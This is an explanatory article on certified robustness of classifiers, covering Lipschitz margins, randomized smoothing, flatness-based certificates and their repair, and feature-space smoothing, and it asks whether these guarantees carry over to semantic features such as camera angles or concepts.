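# Can robustness guarantees for learned features be extended to semantic features?

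## Local robustness, learned features and semantic features

Robustness certification is a field of machine learning that seeks proofs that a model's answer stays the same whenever its input changes by less than a stated amount. The field began with work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that a neural network classifies differently from the originals. Most existing proofs measure the change by quantities that mean nothing to people, such as the combined change in all the pixel values of an image. Users of a classifier tend to worry about other changes, such as a face beginning to smile, a camera turning by a few degrees or someone rewording a sentence. These are changes in semantic features, the properties that people recognise, and in 2026 several research groups tried to extend the existing guarantees to such features.

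*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one branch of the field, traces the field back to two groups, around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, who independently found the weakness in the early 2010s. Many defences followed, but most held up against known attacks only until someone tuned a stronger one. A robustness proof removes that worry within the region it covers, because it rules out every successful attack there, including those no one has tried yet.

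### Encoders, heads and certificates

A classifier f takes an input x, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. For many purposes it helps to split the network into an encoder φ and a head ψ. The encoder turns x into a list of numbers φ(x), called the learned features of x. The head computes a score for each label from those numbers, and f returns the label with the highest score. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, write this as f = ψ∘φ, which means applying φ first and then ψ. We can choose where to split the network, and their theory even allows a split at the beginning, where the features are the input itself. The possible values of φ(x) form the neural feature space. Researchers usually measure closeness in this space by Euclidean distance or by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers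 and equals 1 when they point the same way.

Learned features need not match properties that have names. Petzka and colleagues cite an early finding by Szegedy's group that an arbitrary direction in feature space is about as easy to interpret as a single coordinate of φ(x). So even where the feature space carries meaning, its coordinate axes don't indicate which directions are meaningful.

Local robustness is a property of a classifier at one input. The classifier is ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. A certificate for a particular ε, called the certified radius, is either a proof of this or a statistical guarantee with a known chance of error. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier can have either robustness or certifiability without the other. Heavy training on distorted images may make a network robust without giving anyone a way to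 prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the exact distance from an input to its decision boundary, even when that distance is tiny.

A certificate also shows only that the model's answer is stable. If the model misclassifies x, it gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius.

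### A margin divided by a Lipschitz constant

For common networks, deciding whether a given radius holds is NP-complete, which in practice rules out finding the exact radius for large models. Practical methods instead compute a radius that is guaranteed to hold but may be smaller than the exact one.

The oldest of them uses the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how far a function's output can move per unit of movement in its input. Suppose the list of scores F(x) has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance. Moving the input by a distance s then moves the list of scores by at most Ls. The most damaging use of that movement pushes the top score down and the runner-up score up by equal amounts, which narrows the gap between them by √2·Ls. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

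margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is the top score minus the runner-up. With scores of 3 and 1 the margin is 2. If L = 1 the radius is about 1.41, and if L = 10 it is about 0.14. Some authors bound the margin directly instead of the whole list of scores, and for them the √2 disappears. Radii from different papers are comparable only once this is clear.

L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually much larger than the true constant, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, and the margin of 2 then certifies a radius of about 0.001. Engineers address this by building networks from layers whose constants are at most 1 and training them to produce large margins. *LipNeXt* (2026) applies this approach to models with a billion parameters. Transformers,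 the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to certify because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

### Randomized smoothing

The other basic tool asks nothing of the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. To classify x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, run f on the result, repeat many times, and take the most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer under the noise. If p exceeds one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

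R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so noise of σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.64. At p = 0.99 the radius grows to about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst case over all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability p around x. Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the probability falls most for a classifier with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. In the example above, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where the winning answer loses its majority. The result is tight. For any longer shift, the smoothed answer changes for some classifier with the same p, so nobody can certify a larger ball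 from p alone.

The guarantee applies to g, and the original network f may remain fragile. It also depends on an estimate of p, which Cohen and colleagues made from 100,000 noisy copies per image, accepting a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that was too large. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. A change of length 1 can alter 100 pixel values by 25 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Later work improved these results by cleaning the noisy copies before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, give state-of-the-art results when used for this cleaning.

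*LipNeXt* argues that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unfit for security-critical uses. This objection is weaker for semantic features, because it is often far less certain that the coordinates track the intended property at all. Smoothing also has a major advantage for semantic features because its theorem holds for any function of a list of numbers, whether they are pixels, camera angles or the inputs of an image generator.

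### Two guarantees on features

"Feature-space robustness" can refer to either of two guarantees, and they concern different halves of the network.

One is a guarantee that the head's answer stays the same when the features move by a limited amount. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) includes a lemma of this kind. Its classifier scores each label by the cosine similarity between the image's features and a reference vector for the label. If the best label leads by 0.2, the answer stays the same under any movement of the features up to length 0.1, because such a movement can lower the best score by at most 0.1 and raise any other score by at most 0.1. Petzka and colleagues study a related property, which they call "feature robustness". They hold the encoder fixed, disturb the features, and measure the average change in the model's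 loss, its numerical penalty for error.

The other is a guarantee that the encoder's features stay similar when the input changes. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the input and average the resulting features. They then prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the features of an original image and an altered one.

Together, the head's tolerance and the encoder's stability guarantee that small enough input changes won't change the answer. For example, if the head tolerates a feature change of 0.1 and the encoder changes its features by at most 2 units per unit of input change, the answer stays the same for input changes up to 0.05. Neither property is enough alone. The head's tolerance covers points in feature space that real inputs may never produce, and the encoder's stability can't guarantee a stable answer unless the head's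 tolerance is also known.

The combination also does not make the features semantic. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of an encoder that maps every text to the same vector, which is perfectly stable but useless. To address this, the paper lists for each text a family of edits that preserve its meaning, such as swapping in a synonym, and a family that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. A good encoder's output changes little under every edit in the first family and a lot under every edit in the second. An ordinary Lipschitz bound or smoothing radius measures only the first property. This seems to be the main reason a proof about learned features is not by itself a proof about meaning.

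### Semantic robustness

In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) formally define what a semantic guarantee should promise. They describe a scene by a list of values θ, which may include the position and colour of a car, the camera pose, the lighting and the weather. A process R, such as a graphics program or a camera, turns θ into an image, and the model F classifies the image. The model is semantically robust at θ if, for every θ′ close to θ, the output F(R(θ′)) is close or equal to F(R(θ)).

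The definition has the same form as ordinary local robustness, with R placed in front of the model. R and the model together form a single function from scene values to answers, and in principle one can bound its Lipschitz constant or smooth it like any other function. But a small step in θ can be a very large step in pixels. Repainting a car changes every pixel the car occupies, so a pixel radius of 0.5 or even 3 does not help.

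Violations are easy to find. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, rendered a teapot from every side and found that a small change in viewpoint reduced a well-known network's confidence in "teapot" from 100% to almost 0%. People in their laboratory recognised the object from all angles. Jain and colleagues adapted standard attack algorithms to search over θ, and one of them reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%. Such searches can refute robustness but cannot prove it, because a search that finds no violation may have missed one.

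Real photographs come without a list θ, but a second definition doesn't need one. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses an operator Δ(x, f), implemented with an image generator, that edits image x with respect to a named feature f. In its simplest form, the definition requires the model's output to be the same before and after the edit. One test used the driving rule that a car must not accelerate if there is a vehicle close ahead in the same lane. Changing that vehicle's color to blue, green or teal consistently produced failures. SEFAR is a testing method and does not certify robustness, but its definition shows that semantic robustness can be defined without a renderer.

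### Three kinds of semantic feature space

To certify anything, one needs a space in which to measure semantic change. Researchers have used three kinds.

The most direct semantic features are a generator's settings, such as camera angle, lighting and object position. These are numbers with units, so a certificate might cover camera angles within five degrees of the original. Trained generative models offer a looser version, a latent space of input values from which they produce images. Moving through this space can change a facial attribute or the weather, but individual coordinates often have no name. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, therefore call such movement "geometric" and keep the word "semantic" for changes to named properties.

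Researchers can use distances between embeddings when they have no generator with known settings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text or an image, ideally so that things with similar meanings get nearby embeddings. Text needs a measure like this because it is discrete, so one cannot add 0.01 to a word. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, define the neighbourhood of a sentence as all texts whose embeddings under a reference model lie within a distance η of the original's. The answer comes from a different model, the one under attack. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, work with models that place images and texts in one shared space. They explicitly assume that an image's cosine similarity to a phrase describing a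 property measures how strongly the image shows that property.

In a list of concepts, each coordinate has an explicit meaning. It is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a bird has a striped wing, and the distance between two lists is the number of answers that differ. In their main experiments on bird photographs, Zhang and colleagues used 15 concepts, which allow 32,768 different lists, 121 of them within two changes of any given list. Because the smallest possible change is one whole concept, smoothing has to flip concepts at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

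The result can depend on the choice of space. Earlier studies disagreed about whether models that reason through named concepts are more robust than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies treating different notions of robustness, and different kinds of change, as the same.

### Four questions for any extension

A certified radius for semantic features requires a measure of distance, but five degrees of camera movement and a change from noon to dusk have no common unit. Jain and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether any one function can capture distance in their semantic space, and they add that a suitable one should also approximate human perception. If the distance is poorly chosen, the certified radius is hard to use even though it is correct.

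A guarantee about semantic features depends on how the semantic space is linked to real inputs. A proof about camera angles applies to photographs only as far as the renderer resembles a camera, and a proof about concepts applies only as far as the system identifies those concepts correctly in the image. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) shows how much can depend on this link. It tested a concept-based bird classifier on corrupted images. When the classifier received the exact outline of each body part, it made no errors on the images it certified most firmly, while an ordinary network had a 21.2% error rate on an equally large share of images. When a trained component had to find the parts, the concept-based classifier did worse, with a 19.7% error rate against 2.3% for the ordinary network. When both were trained under equal conditions, the apparent advantage of using concepts disappeared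 because both error rates fell to roughly zero.

Certificates differ in the region they cover. Standard smoothing certifies a ball, so the nearest decision boundary in any direction limits how far the certificate reaches in every direction. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, argue that natural variation is instead large along a few directions and negligible along most. Other certificates cover a single path through an embedding, or every concept list within a few changes of the original. Two methods can therefore both certify robustness "to semantic change" while covering regions that hardly overlap.

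Local robustness theory assumes that the correct label stays constant throughout the neighbourhood. This is almost always true for invisible pixel changes, but semantic changes can be large enough to change the correct label. Mozumder and colleagues deal with this by varying only features that are irrelevant to the requirement under test, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead. A radius in an embedding space doesn't exclude relevant changes in this way. If a sentence's negation falls within the radius, the certificate proves that the model will give both sentences the same answer, even though the answer should change.

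## Guarantees on the part of the network that reads the features

The head of a network is usually much simpler than the encoder. In most image classifiers it is a single matrix of weights W, with one row per label, followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If h = φ(x) is the list of learned features, the scores are Wh. Researchers began the main line of theory about such heads to explain why trained networks do well on data they have never seen. In 2025 researchers turned its central quantity, relative flatness, into a robustness certificate. A September 2026 paper showed that this certificate can be false and gave a corrected one.

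### Moving the features or moving the weights

Training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. If the loss hardly rises when the weights move a little away from that point, the minimum is flat, and flat minima often go with good performance on new data. Petzka and colleagues explain the link with a short piece of algebra. Suppose the features change from h to h + Ah, where A is a square matrix. Then

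W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h.

Changing the features h by Ah has the same effect on the scores as changing the weights W by WA. For example, if A multiplies everything by 0.01, making every feature 1% larger has the same effect as making every weight 1% larger. Other matrices strengthen a single feature or add part of one feature to another. If h is not zero, any change to h can be written as Ah for some matrix A. The equivalence requires only that the layer reading the features be linear.

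The exact definition of feature robustness uses a matrix A of norm at most 1 to move the features of every training example from h to h + αAh. The loss at the new point is computed against the label that is correct there. The model is feature robust, for a given δ and ε, if the average loss over these examples changes by at most ε in either direction for every α from 0 to δ. Since Ah is never longer than h, δ = 0.01 means that the features move by at most 1% of their length.

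The generalization gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. To connect it to feature robustness, Petzka and colleagues draw A at random, which surrounds each training example with a cloud of nearby points in feature space. The gap then splits into two parts:

generalization gap = representativeness + feature robustness.

Representativeness is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss over the clouds. The feature robustness term is the average loss over the clouds minus the loss on the training examples. Adding the two cancels the average loss over the clouds, so the equation holds for any choice of clouds. It is informative when the clouds resemble the real data, because representativeness is then close to zero and the gap depends almost entirely on how the head behaves near the training examples.

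Relative flatness, written κ, estimates the second part from the weights. Let w_s be row s of W, and let H_st be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights in rows s and t. Then

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · Tr(H_st),

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows, ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is the inner product of two rows, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Despite the name, κ is small when the loss surface is flat. The inner products correct a known defect of older measures. In many networks one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of another by 10 without changing any output. This changes the second derivatives but leaves κ as it was.

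The main theorem concerns a model at a local minimum of the average training loss. It requires that the correct label stay constant when the features of a training example move by up to a fraction δ of their length. Averaged over random rotations A, the model is then feature robust with

ε = δ²κ/(2m) + terms of order δ³,

where m is the number of features.

The proof rewrites movement of the features as movement of the weights and expands the average loss around its minimum. The first-order term is zero because the loss has no slope there. The second-order term contains the curvature, and averaging over rotations spreads the curvature evenly over m directions, which gives the division by m.

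The first step requires label constancy. Moving the weights shows how the loss changes when each example keeps its old label, which matches feature robustness only if that label is still correct. Petzka and colleagues tested this premise on artificial data with four clusters in two classes, using 100 datasets of 500 points for each distance between the clusters. When the clusters were far apart, flatness correlated with the generalization gap. The correlation weakened as the clusters moved closer and vanished once nearby points often had different labels.

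### A certificate built from flatness

The theorem averages over training examples and directions, whereas an attacker picks one example and the most damaging direction. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They call a model robust at x, for a radius δ and a tolerance ε, if no input within δ of x raises the loss by more than ε. Their loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. As long as this loss stays below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct label has more than half the probability, so the model's answer cannot change.

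Their argument starts from an encoder with Lipschitz constant L whose features always have length at least r. An input change of length δ then moves the features by at most a fraction Δ = Lδ/r of their length. The identity turns this into a movement of the weights, and expanding the loss of the single example gives

loss increase ≤ Δ · ‖W‖ · ‖slope‖ + Δ²B/2 + a cubic remainder.

Here ‖W‖ is the overall size of the weights, and the slope is how fast this example's loss changes with the weights. B is a simpler upper bound on the example's own κ. For a model "at a minimum", Walter and colleagues drop the first term and solve what remains for a certified radius. They intend the radius to show how flatness affects robustness, not to be tight enough for practical use.

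They also derive an exact formula for B at one example:

B = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j),

where p_j is the probability of label j. With two labels at 50% each, the sum is 0.5. At 99% and 1% it is about 0.02, which makes B 25 times smaller for the same weights and the same length of h. Flatness at a point therefore depends heavily on the model's confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong.

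Walter and colleagues observed this when they attacked image classifiers with a standard method that changes the image in small steps, each chosen to raise the loss. No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 intensity levels. B rose to a sharp peak at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the prediction settled on the wrong label. The paper calls these flat regions, where the model gives a wrong label with high confidence, the "Uncanny Valley". A certificate based on flatness alone would give such an altered image a large radius.

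A second experiment shows that flatness can have little to do with the distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying the last layer's weights by s multiplies all scores by s. The highest score stays the highest, so every image keeps its label, but the model becomes more confident and B shrinks. Attacks reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0% with s = 1, but the same kind of attack left it at 93% with s = 100, as high as on unaltered images. The attack failed because the flat surface had no slope for it to follow, but the altered images found at s = 1 still fooled the scaled network every time.

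Flatness did predict how quickly the loss rises close to an image. Under much smaller attacks, a flattened network's loss stayed nearly constant up to some distance from the image and then rose sharply. This distance was greater for networks with a lower B at the original image. For a network trained on attacked images, it was about 20 times as great, although that network's curvature was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness gives only local robustness.

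### A certified radius that is false

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found an error in the step that drops the slope. Training brings the slope of the average loss to zero, but the slopes for individual examples can be nonzero as long as they cancel. A certificate for one example needs that example's own slope, so the step can't drop it.

The smallest counterexample has one feature, equal to the input itself, and two labels, 0 and 1. The training set contains the input 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3 at this input. The weights 0 for label 0 and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for label 1 achieve this, and all other optimal weights give the same probabilities.

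If the feature decreases slightly, the loss on each of the two examples with label 1 rises at a rate of 0.231 per unit, and the loss on the one example with label 0 falls at a rate of 0.462 per unit. These changes cancel (2 × 0.231 − 0.462 = 0), so the average loss has zero slope even though the loss on each example has a nonzero slope.

Moving the input of one example with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by log(1 + 2^(−0.99)) − log(1.5), or about 0.00232. In the published bound, B = (log 2)² · 4/9 ≈ 0.2135. With L = 1 and r = 0.99, the quadratic term is 0.0000109 and the cubic term is about 0.0000001. The bound is their sum, 0.000011, and the true increase is more than 210 times as large. For a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, the published expression certifies a radius of 2.99 × 10⁻². The move of 0.01 is well within that radius, but it raises the loss by about 23 times the tolerance.

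The theorem of Petzka and colleagues still holds in this example. If all three inputs move to 0.99 and keep their labels, the average loss rises by about 0.0000053. For these weights κ is (log 2)² · 2/9 ≈ 0.107, so the theorem's formula δ²κ/(2m) gives the same value. The theorem applies to the average loss, and Walter and colleagues made an error by applying the same reasoning to each example separately.

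The premise fails even on a clean dataset, which would not give one input two different labels as the counterexample does. If a linear head can separate the classes perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss further, so training never reaches a finite minimum and the loss on every example keeps some slope.

### The repaired radius

Opazo's repair keeps the slope and bounds the curvature in a different way. Let g be the slope of the example's loss with respect to its features, and let D be the largest distance between any two rows of W. Along any direction of unit length, the curvature of the loss equals the variance of a random quantity. To produce it, draw a label according to the model's probabilities and take that label's row of W, measured along the chosen direction. These values span a range of at most D, and the variance of anything with range D is at most D²/4. A feature movement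 of length ρ therefore raises the loss by at most

‖g‖ρ + D²ρ²/8.

Setting this equal to the tolerance ε gives a quadratic equation in ρ, and its positive solution is the certified radius:

ρ = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2)).

In the counterexample, ‖g‖ = (log 2)/3 ≈ 0.2310 and D = log 2 ≈ 0.6931. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the square root is about 0.2311, so ρ = 0.0002/0.4621 ≈ 4.33 × 10⁻⁴. The published radius was about 69 times too large.

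| | Loss increase for a move of 0.01 | Radius for ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound | 0.000011 | 0.0299 |
| Repaired bound | 0.002317 | 0.000433 |
| Exact value | 0.002316 | 0.000433 |

The same formula can certify that the label does not change. In the example, the loss starts at log 1.5 and the label stays the same while the loss is below log 2, so the tolerance is log(4/3) ≈ 0.288. This gives a repaired radius of 0.99, slightly less than the true distance of 1 to the decision boundary, where the feature reaches 0 and the two labels tie.

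Certifying a label doesn't require curvature for a linear head, though. The distance in feature space at which label j ties with the winning label i is the difference between their scores divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖, and the smallest of these distances is the exact radius. In the example, this radius is 0.693/0.693 = 1. The repaired certificate is useful for a stronger guarantee that the model's confidence in the correct label will not fall by more than a set amount.

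Opazo then tested whether the omitted term matters in trained networks, using five ResNets, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For 2,048 test images per network, Opazo moved the final features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the movement was 0.1% of the features' length, the omitted term was typically 10.6 times as large as the quadratic term that the published certificate keeps. For movements up to 0.3%, the true loss increase exceeded that quadratic term for every image in every network. At a tolerance of 0.10, the radius computed from curvature alone did not hold for 24% of network-image pairs.

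The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was only 4% above the true increase for the smallest movements, but typically 38 times too high when the features moved by 1% of their length. The bound applies only to features, and turning it into a radius for images requires dividing by a Lipschitz constant for the encoder, which was not computed in the experiment.

Another defect makes the published certificate's radius arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all scores equally, so the softmax output stays the same, but the size of W changes, and B with it. In the counterexample, the weights 10 and 10.693 define the same classifier as 0 and 0.693, yet the published radius drops from 0.0299 to about 0.0014, which is still more than three times too large. The repaired formula uses only differences between rows, so it gives both versions the same radius.

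### Comparing losses across real inputs

Flatness describes the surroundings of a point in feature space, including places that no real input reaches. This is a serious problem for text, where most of the space between representations corresponds to no sentence at all. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, avoid it by comparing only real inputs with one another. They choose a hidden layer of the network and a distance d in it. The volatility of an input x is the average, over other inputs x′ from the data, of

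|loss(x) − loss(x′)| / d(x, x′).

Two film reviews with losses of 0.1 and 2.1 contribute 4 to the average if their representations are 0.5 apart, and 0.2 if they are 10 apart, because the difference in loss is divided by the distance. A model is "knowledge continuous" at level ε if its expected volatility is below ε.

Unlike the flatness theory, this definition does not assume label constancy, which is an advantage for semantic features. It computes the loss of each input against that input's own correct label. For example, "I am happy" and "I am sad" can lie close together and have opposite sentiments, but if the model classifies both correctly with equal confidence, the pair adds nothing to the volatility.

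The guarantee Sun and colleagues derive from it is weaker than it looks. They take a reference set A of inputs and consider all inputs whose representations lie within δ of it. Their theorem for unbounded representation spaces limits the share of these inputs whose loss differs from that of other data by more than η on average. The limit is εδ/(η(1 − P(A))), where P(A) is the share of the data in A.

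A simple case contradicts this. Suppose 1% of the data form a tight cluster with a loss of 10, and the rest have a loss of 0 and lie at distance 1 from the cluster. The expected volatility is about 0.2. With the cluster as A, δ = 0.5 and η = 5, the theorem allows at most 2% of the inputs near A to have an unusual loss, but all of them do. The theorem uses the factor 1 − P(A) as the share of the data near A, which gives 99% in this case when the true share is 1%. Low expected volatility does imply that at most a fraction ε/t of inputs can have a volatility above t, but an attacker can look for exactly those inputs.

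Volatility works better as a practical measure. Sun and colleagues compared language models on film reviews under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Average volatility explained 35% of the differences in the attack's success rate. When they added volatility to the training loss of BERT, an older language model, its accuracy under attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1%, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews also rose slightly.

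The result depends on the choice of the distance d. Sun and colleagues point out that if d is the same for every pair of distinct inputs, the volatility of any model with finite losses falls to zero as d grows without limit. Such a distance makes every model look robust, but it carries no information about meaning.

### Unlimited movement in a random direction

All the guarantees so far weaken as the features move further. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only within a random line or low-dimensional subspace through the original features. The paper uses this attacker to model an encoder with no useful Lipschitz constant, in which a tiny change to the image can move the features far. The correct label stays the same because the change to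 the image is small.

A classifier that must always output a label cannot withstand this attacker. In a very large ball in feature space, at least one label fills no more than half the volume, because the labels divide the space between them. If the attacker moves an example with that label far enough in a random direction, the chance that it gets a different label is close to one half or higher. Balcan and colleagues prove this for every classifier with two or more labels, no matter how well the encoder separates the classes.

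Letting their classifier answer "don't know" makes the attack much less likely to succeed. The classifier gives an input the label of the nearest training example if that example lies within a small distance τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause an error, the attacker must therefore move the input to within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example lies at distance r, a random line passes within τ of it with a probability of roughly (τ/r)^(n−1), where n is the number of features. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, this is practically zero, even after multiplying by the number of training examples.

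In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 512 features, an attacker limited to moving the features along a random line fooled an ordinary linear head on 100% of images. The abstaining classifier made errors on 4.8% of attacked images and declined to answer on 3.3% of unaltered ones. Increasing τ and discarding more training examples close to another class reduced the errors to 2.8% but raised the abstentions to 10.6%.

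Balcan and colleagues suggest that their attacker could also represent changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which people notice but don't affect the correct label. Their theory would then apply to semantic changes, if those changes moved the features in random directions.

### What remains when the features are semantic

If we replace φ(x) with a list of semantic coordinates, such as answers to questions about a bird or the position of a camera, the theories above depend on four premises, some of which hold better than others.

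The identity between moving features and moving weights holds for any coordinates that a linear layer takes as input. If a classifier first predicts the answers to a list of questions about a bird and then computes a weighted sum of them, the identity, the exact label radius and Opazo's certificate all apply to those answers unchanged. The identity does not apply to camera angles, because an angle affects the scores only through a renderer and a whole network, so no weight matrix multiplies it directly. It also does not apply to distances between sentences in a reference model's embeddings, because the model that gives the answer never takes those embeddings as input.

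**Smoothness.** The theorem on relative flatness holds only for small movements, but a yes-or-no answer can only jump between 0 and 1. Opazo's bound remains valid for a jump of that size, but it is loose at larger distances, which suggests that the radius will often be too small to include even one changed answer. For labels, the exact formula avoids this problem. With continuous scene settings, smoothness depends on the renderer as well as the network, because the image can change abruptly when an object comes out from behind another.

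**Label constancy.** Moving to semantic features weakens this premise most, because a semantic coordinate is often useful precisely because it helps determine the label. Petzka and colleagues examine the case where the correct output varies smoothly around the training examples. Feature robustness can then include a term proportional to δ, while flatness still contributes only at order δ². For small δ, the change in the correct output outweighs the curvature, and a low κ no longer indicates a small change in loss. Opazo's inequality still holds because it bounds the loss against the original label, but a small increase in that loss is a fault if the label should have changed. Volatility avoids this problem by using each input's own label, but it gives no usable guarantee for a single input.

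Petzka and colleagues also assume that two inputs with the same features always have the same correct label. This is plausible with 512 learned features, but less so when the features are 15 answers about a bird, because two species may well share all 15.

**Random directions.** A guarantee for random directions may not cover a specific change, such as a smile or a darker sky. The flatness theorem divides the total curvature by the number of features, m, but all of the curvature could lie along one direction. With 512 features, the loss could then curve 512 times as much in that direction as on average. Rotating the coordinates at random also requires them to share a unit, which semantic coordinates often don't. The abstention theorem allows some departure from randomness. If certain subspaces are up to k times as likely as under a uniform choice, its error bound grows roughly k-fold, but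 no finite k covers an attacker who can always choose the brightness direction.

Semantic spaces also tend to have few dimensions, which weakens the abstention theorem's guarantee. If τ is half of r, and ignoring a constant in the theorem, the chance of hitting a given ball is 0.5⁵¹¹ for 512 features but 0.5¹⁴, or about 0.00006, for 15 coordinates. Multiplying the second figure by 50,000 training examples gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. Opazo's radius and the exact label radius hold in every direction and for any number of coordinates, so both remain mathematically valid for semantic features when a linear head reads them.

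## Guarantees on the encoder: Feature-Space Smoothing

Large pretrained encoders rarely have a useful Lipschitz constant, so Xia and colleagues use randomized smoothing to limit how far the features move. They leave semantic attacks to future work, and their method, Feature-Space Smoothing, covers small pixel changes. The method's lower bound on cosine similarity could still help with semantic features if the features that survive these changes were also the ones people recognise. Researchers have tested that idea since 2019, with mixed results.

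### The cosine bound

Xia and colleagues first scale the encoder's output φ(x) to length 1. The smoothed encoder φ̂ then returns the average of φ(x + noise), where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The strength of the guarantee depends on one number per image, the Gaussian robustness score:

Ŝ(x) = ½ (1 + average cosine similarity between φ(x + noise) and φ(x)).

If the noise never changes the features, Ŝ is 1. An average similarity of 0.9 gives 0.95. The formula moves the similarity from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1, which is what the proof needs. The worst-case argument behind randomized smoothing works for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, not only for the probability of a label. For every input x′ within distance s of x, the theorem states that

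cos(φ̂(x′), φ(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − s/σ) − 1,

provided that s/σ is smaller than Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)). The last step of the proof uses the fact that an average of unit vectors has length at most 1. Stretching φ̂(x′) back to length 1 can therefore only raise a positive similarity.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.5 and solving for s gives the radius within which the similarity stays at 0.5 or more:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)).

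For Ŝ = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the two inverse values are about 1.645 and 0.674, so R is about 0.49. At the shorter distance of 0.25, the theorem guarantees a similarity of at least 2Φ(1.145) − 1, or about 0.75.

The theorem compares the smoothed features of the attacked image with the unsmoothed features of the original. In this example it guarantees only 0.9 even at distance zero, because the noise alone moves the features. The theorem also assumes the exact average over all possible noise, but Xia and colleagues estimate Ŝ from 10,000 noisy copies per image. They describe a confidence bound only for the ordinary smoothing they compare against. If we allow a 0.1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would lower an estimate of 0.95 to about 0.931 and the radius from 0.49 to 0.41. The published feature radii are therefore probably a little too large to count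 as strict certificates.

### From similar features to the same answer

The bound suits heads that compare the features with one reference vector per label. CLIP, a widely used image and text encoder, classifies images this way, using text embeddings as the reference vectors.

Let a_y be the similarity between the image's features and the winning label's vector, a_k the similarity to a rival's vector, and ρ the similarity between the two label vectors. Among all the unit vectors at which the two labels tie, the one closest to the image's features has a cosine similarity to them of

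γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

If the attacked features are more similar than γ to the original ones, they can't have crossed over to the rival. Taking the largest γ over all rivals gives a radius for the answer:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

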